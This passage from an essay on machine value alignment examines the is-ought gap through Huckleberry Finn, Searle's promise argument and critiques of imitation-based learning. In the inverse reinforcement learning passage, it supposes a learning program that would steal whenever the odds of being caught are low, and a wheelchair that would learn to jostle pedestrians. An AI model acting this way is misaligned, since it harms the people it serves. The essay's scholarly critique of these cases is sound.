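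The gap matters when we move from the society's norm to what someone ought to do. People sometimes take that step without noticing, but it needs another premise, such as "everyone ought to do what their society approves of". That premise makes the argument valid, but Huck's situation is a good reason to reject the premise. So is Bennett's other main example, Heinrich Himmler, who organised the murder of millions of people and spoke of it as a heavy burden he had to bear. A group can sincerely hold a norm, find it hard to live up to, and still be terribly wrong.

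In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), the philosopher John Searle tried to cross the gap with an example about a promise:

1. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

The first statement is a fact about what Jones said, and the last is a claim about what he ought to do. Searle added conditions, for example that Jones isn't acting in a play and that nothing more important prevents him from paying. But he argued that the steps don't need a moral premise, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. In his view, a promise is a fact that exists only because of an institution's rules, much as a home run exists only because of the rules of baseball.

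A common reply, which R. M. Hare made at the time, is that someone can describe an institution without accepting its rules. An anthropologist could report that, according to the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay, without having an opinion about whether he really ought to. On this view, anyone who concludes that Jones really ought to pay has already accepted the moral premise that people should keep their promises.

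Huck's situation supports the reply. Early in the novel, he promises Jim that he won't tell anyone about the escape, so by Searle's steps he ought to keep quiet. But slavery was an institution too, and under its rules Miss Watson owned Jim. A parallel argument would start from her legal ownership and conclude that Huck ought to return him. Bennett suspects that promises to slaves didn't count in Huck's morality. Searle could say that both obligations are real and that one outweighs the other. But someone who thinks Huck had no obligation at all to return Jim has to reject the institution of slavery, and describing its rules more accurately won't provide a reason to do that.

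### The case against imitation

Kim and colleagues use the gap to criticise what they call mimetic value alignment, in which a machine gets its values by imitating what people do, say or prefer. They cite Riedl and Harrison's work on stories as an example of research that infers values from behaviour. The alternative is to anchor the machine to a value that doesn't depend on observation. For example, a mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in well-known cases such as lying to a murderer.

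Kim and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't assume machines ought to have our values, because people don't even want to have all the values they observe in one another. Most people cheat a little, for example, but few would want a machine to copy that.

In practice, designers usually choose good examples. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They point out that if it had learned on a crowded New York street, it might have become a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, accept that choosing the examples is reasonable but argue that the machine then gets its ethics from its trainers, who should state and defend their principles. Quixote's honesty in Pharmacy World likewise came from its makers' choice of plot.

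Their own proposal combines principles with observation. One principle is that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would increase its security and he couldn't get away with it, so the theft fails the test.

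What such a principle requires can depend on local norms. In some places, drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and everyone expects this and makes room. Elsewhere, people would consider it wrong. A machine therefore has to learn the local norm from observation to apply the principle, although the norm doesn't justify the principle. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) develop this hybrid approach further in *Taking Principles Seriously*.

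The principles still leave difficult judgements to make. Returning runaway slaves was already a general practice in Missouri and didn't undermine itself, so the test that condemns stealing a watch might allow it. Kim and colleagues' principle of autonomy, which forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent, would protect Jim. But Huck's neighbours would probably have denied that it applied to Jim, and the formula doesn't specify who counts, so someone has to decide that.

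Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticise inverse reinforcement learning, a kind of imitation in which a program watches how others behave and infers what rewards they are pursuing. In their example, a shopper can buy or steal a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to him, and he loses 100 points if he is caught stealing. If a point is worth a dollar, buying gains him 30, and stealing gains him on average 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught. Stealing is therefore better for him whenever that chance is below 30%, and a program that learned from such shoppers would steal too.

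The program might learn what to do without learning why, even if everyone it watches behaves well. When a patient is in pain, one person might call a nurse while another holds the patient's hand, but both follow the norm of caring for people in pain. Stories have an advantage here because they can give a character's reasons. But a learner also has to judge those reasons, since some, like Huck's, are terrible.

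Arnold and colleagues propose that machines store norms as explicit rules, such as "in these circumstances, this act is forbidden", and pursue their other goals within those limits. People could then inspect and correct the rules. Machines could still learn the rules from instruction or observation, so programmers wouldn't have to write them all.

Kim and colleagues object that a machine that learns ethical norms from observation is still deriving "ought" from "is", and that one that learns only facts can't work out what to do from those facts. The objection holds for a machine that obeys every norm it learns, but not for one that stores "people here forbid this" as a fact and decides separately whether to comply.

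### Learned norms as a starting point

Defenders of learning from stories can therefore treat a learned norm as a starting point that the learner may later revise. Children start this way too, since adults teach them not to hit people without first working out a complete theory of ethics. A community's norms also contain information that a newcomer lacks, because a rule that seems pointless may prevent a harm the newcomer has never seen. This is a good reason to follow local customs about queueing, but a much weaker reason to follow a rule that seriously harms people who had no say in it.

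Revising a norm requires some reason to doubt it. Bennett writes that he accepts every part of his own morality but is sure that it could be improved. He therefore tries to let his sympathies influence it, without always following them. Clarke's examples show the weakness of this method, since Huck's sympathies were shaped by some of the prejudice they were supposed to correct.

A conflict between two norms can also give someone a reason to reconsider. Huck disapproves of separating families, and handing Jim to the slave hunters would probably have separated him from his wife and children for good. If Huck had noticed this on the raft, he would have had an argument for protecting Jim that didn't require him to reject slavery first.

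A machine that serves people from many societies has no single set of norms to start from. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. Stories could help by showing what those beliefs are. But the result of combining them depends on whose beliefs are included, and majorities can be unjust to people they leave out. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania in 1838, where delegates voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote.
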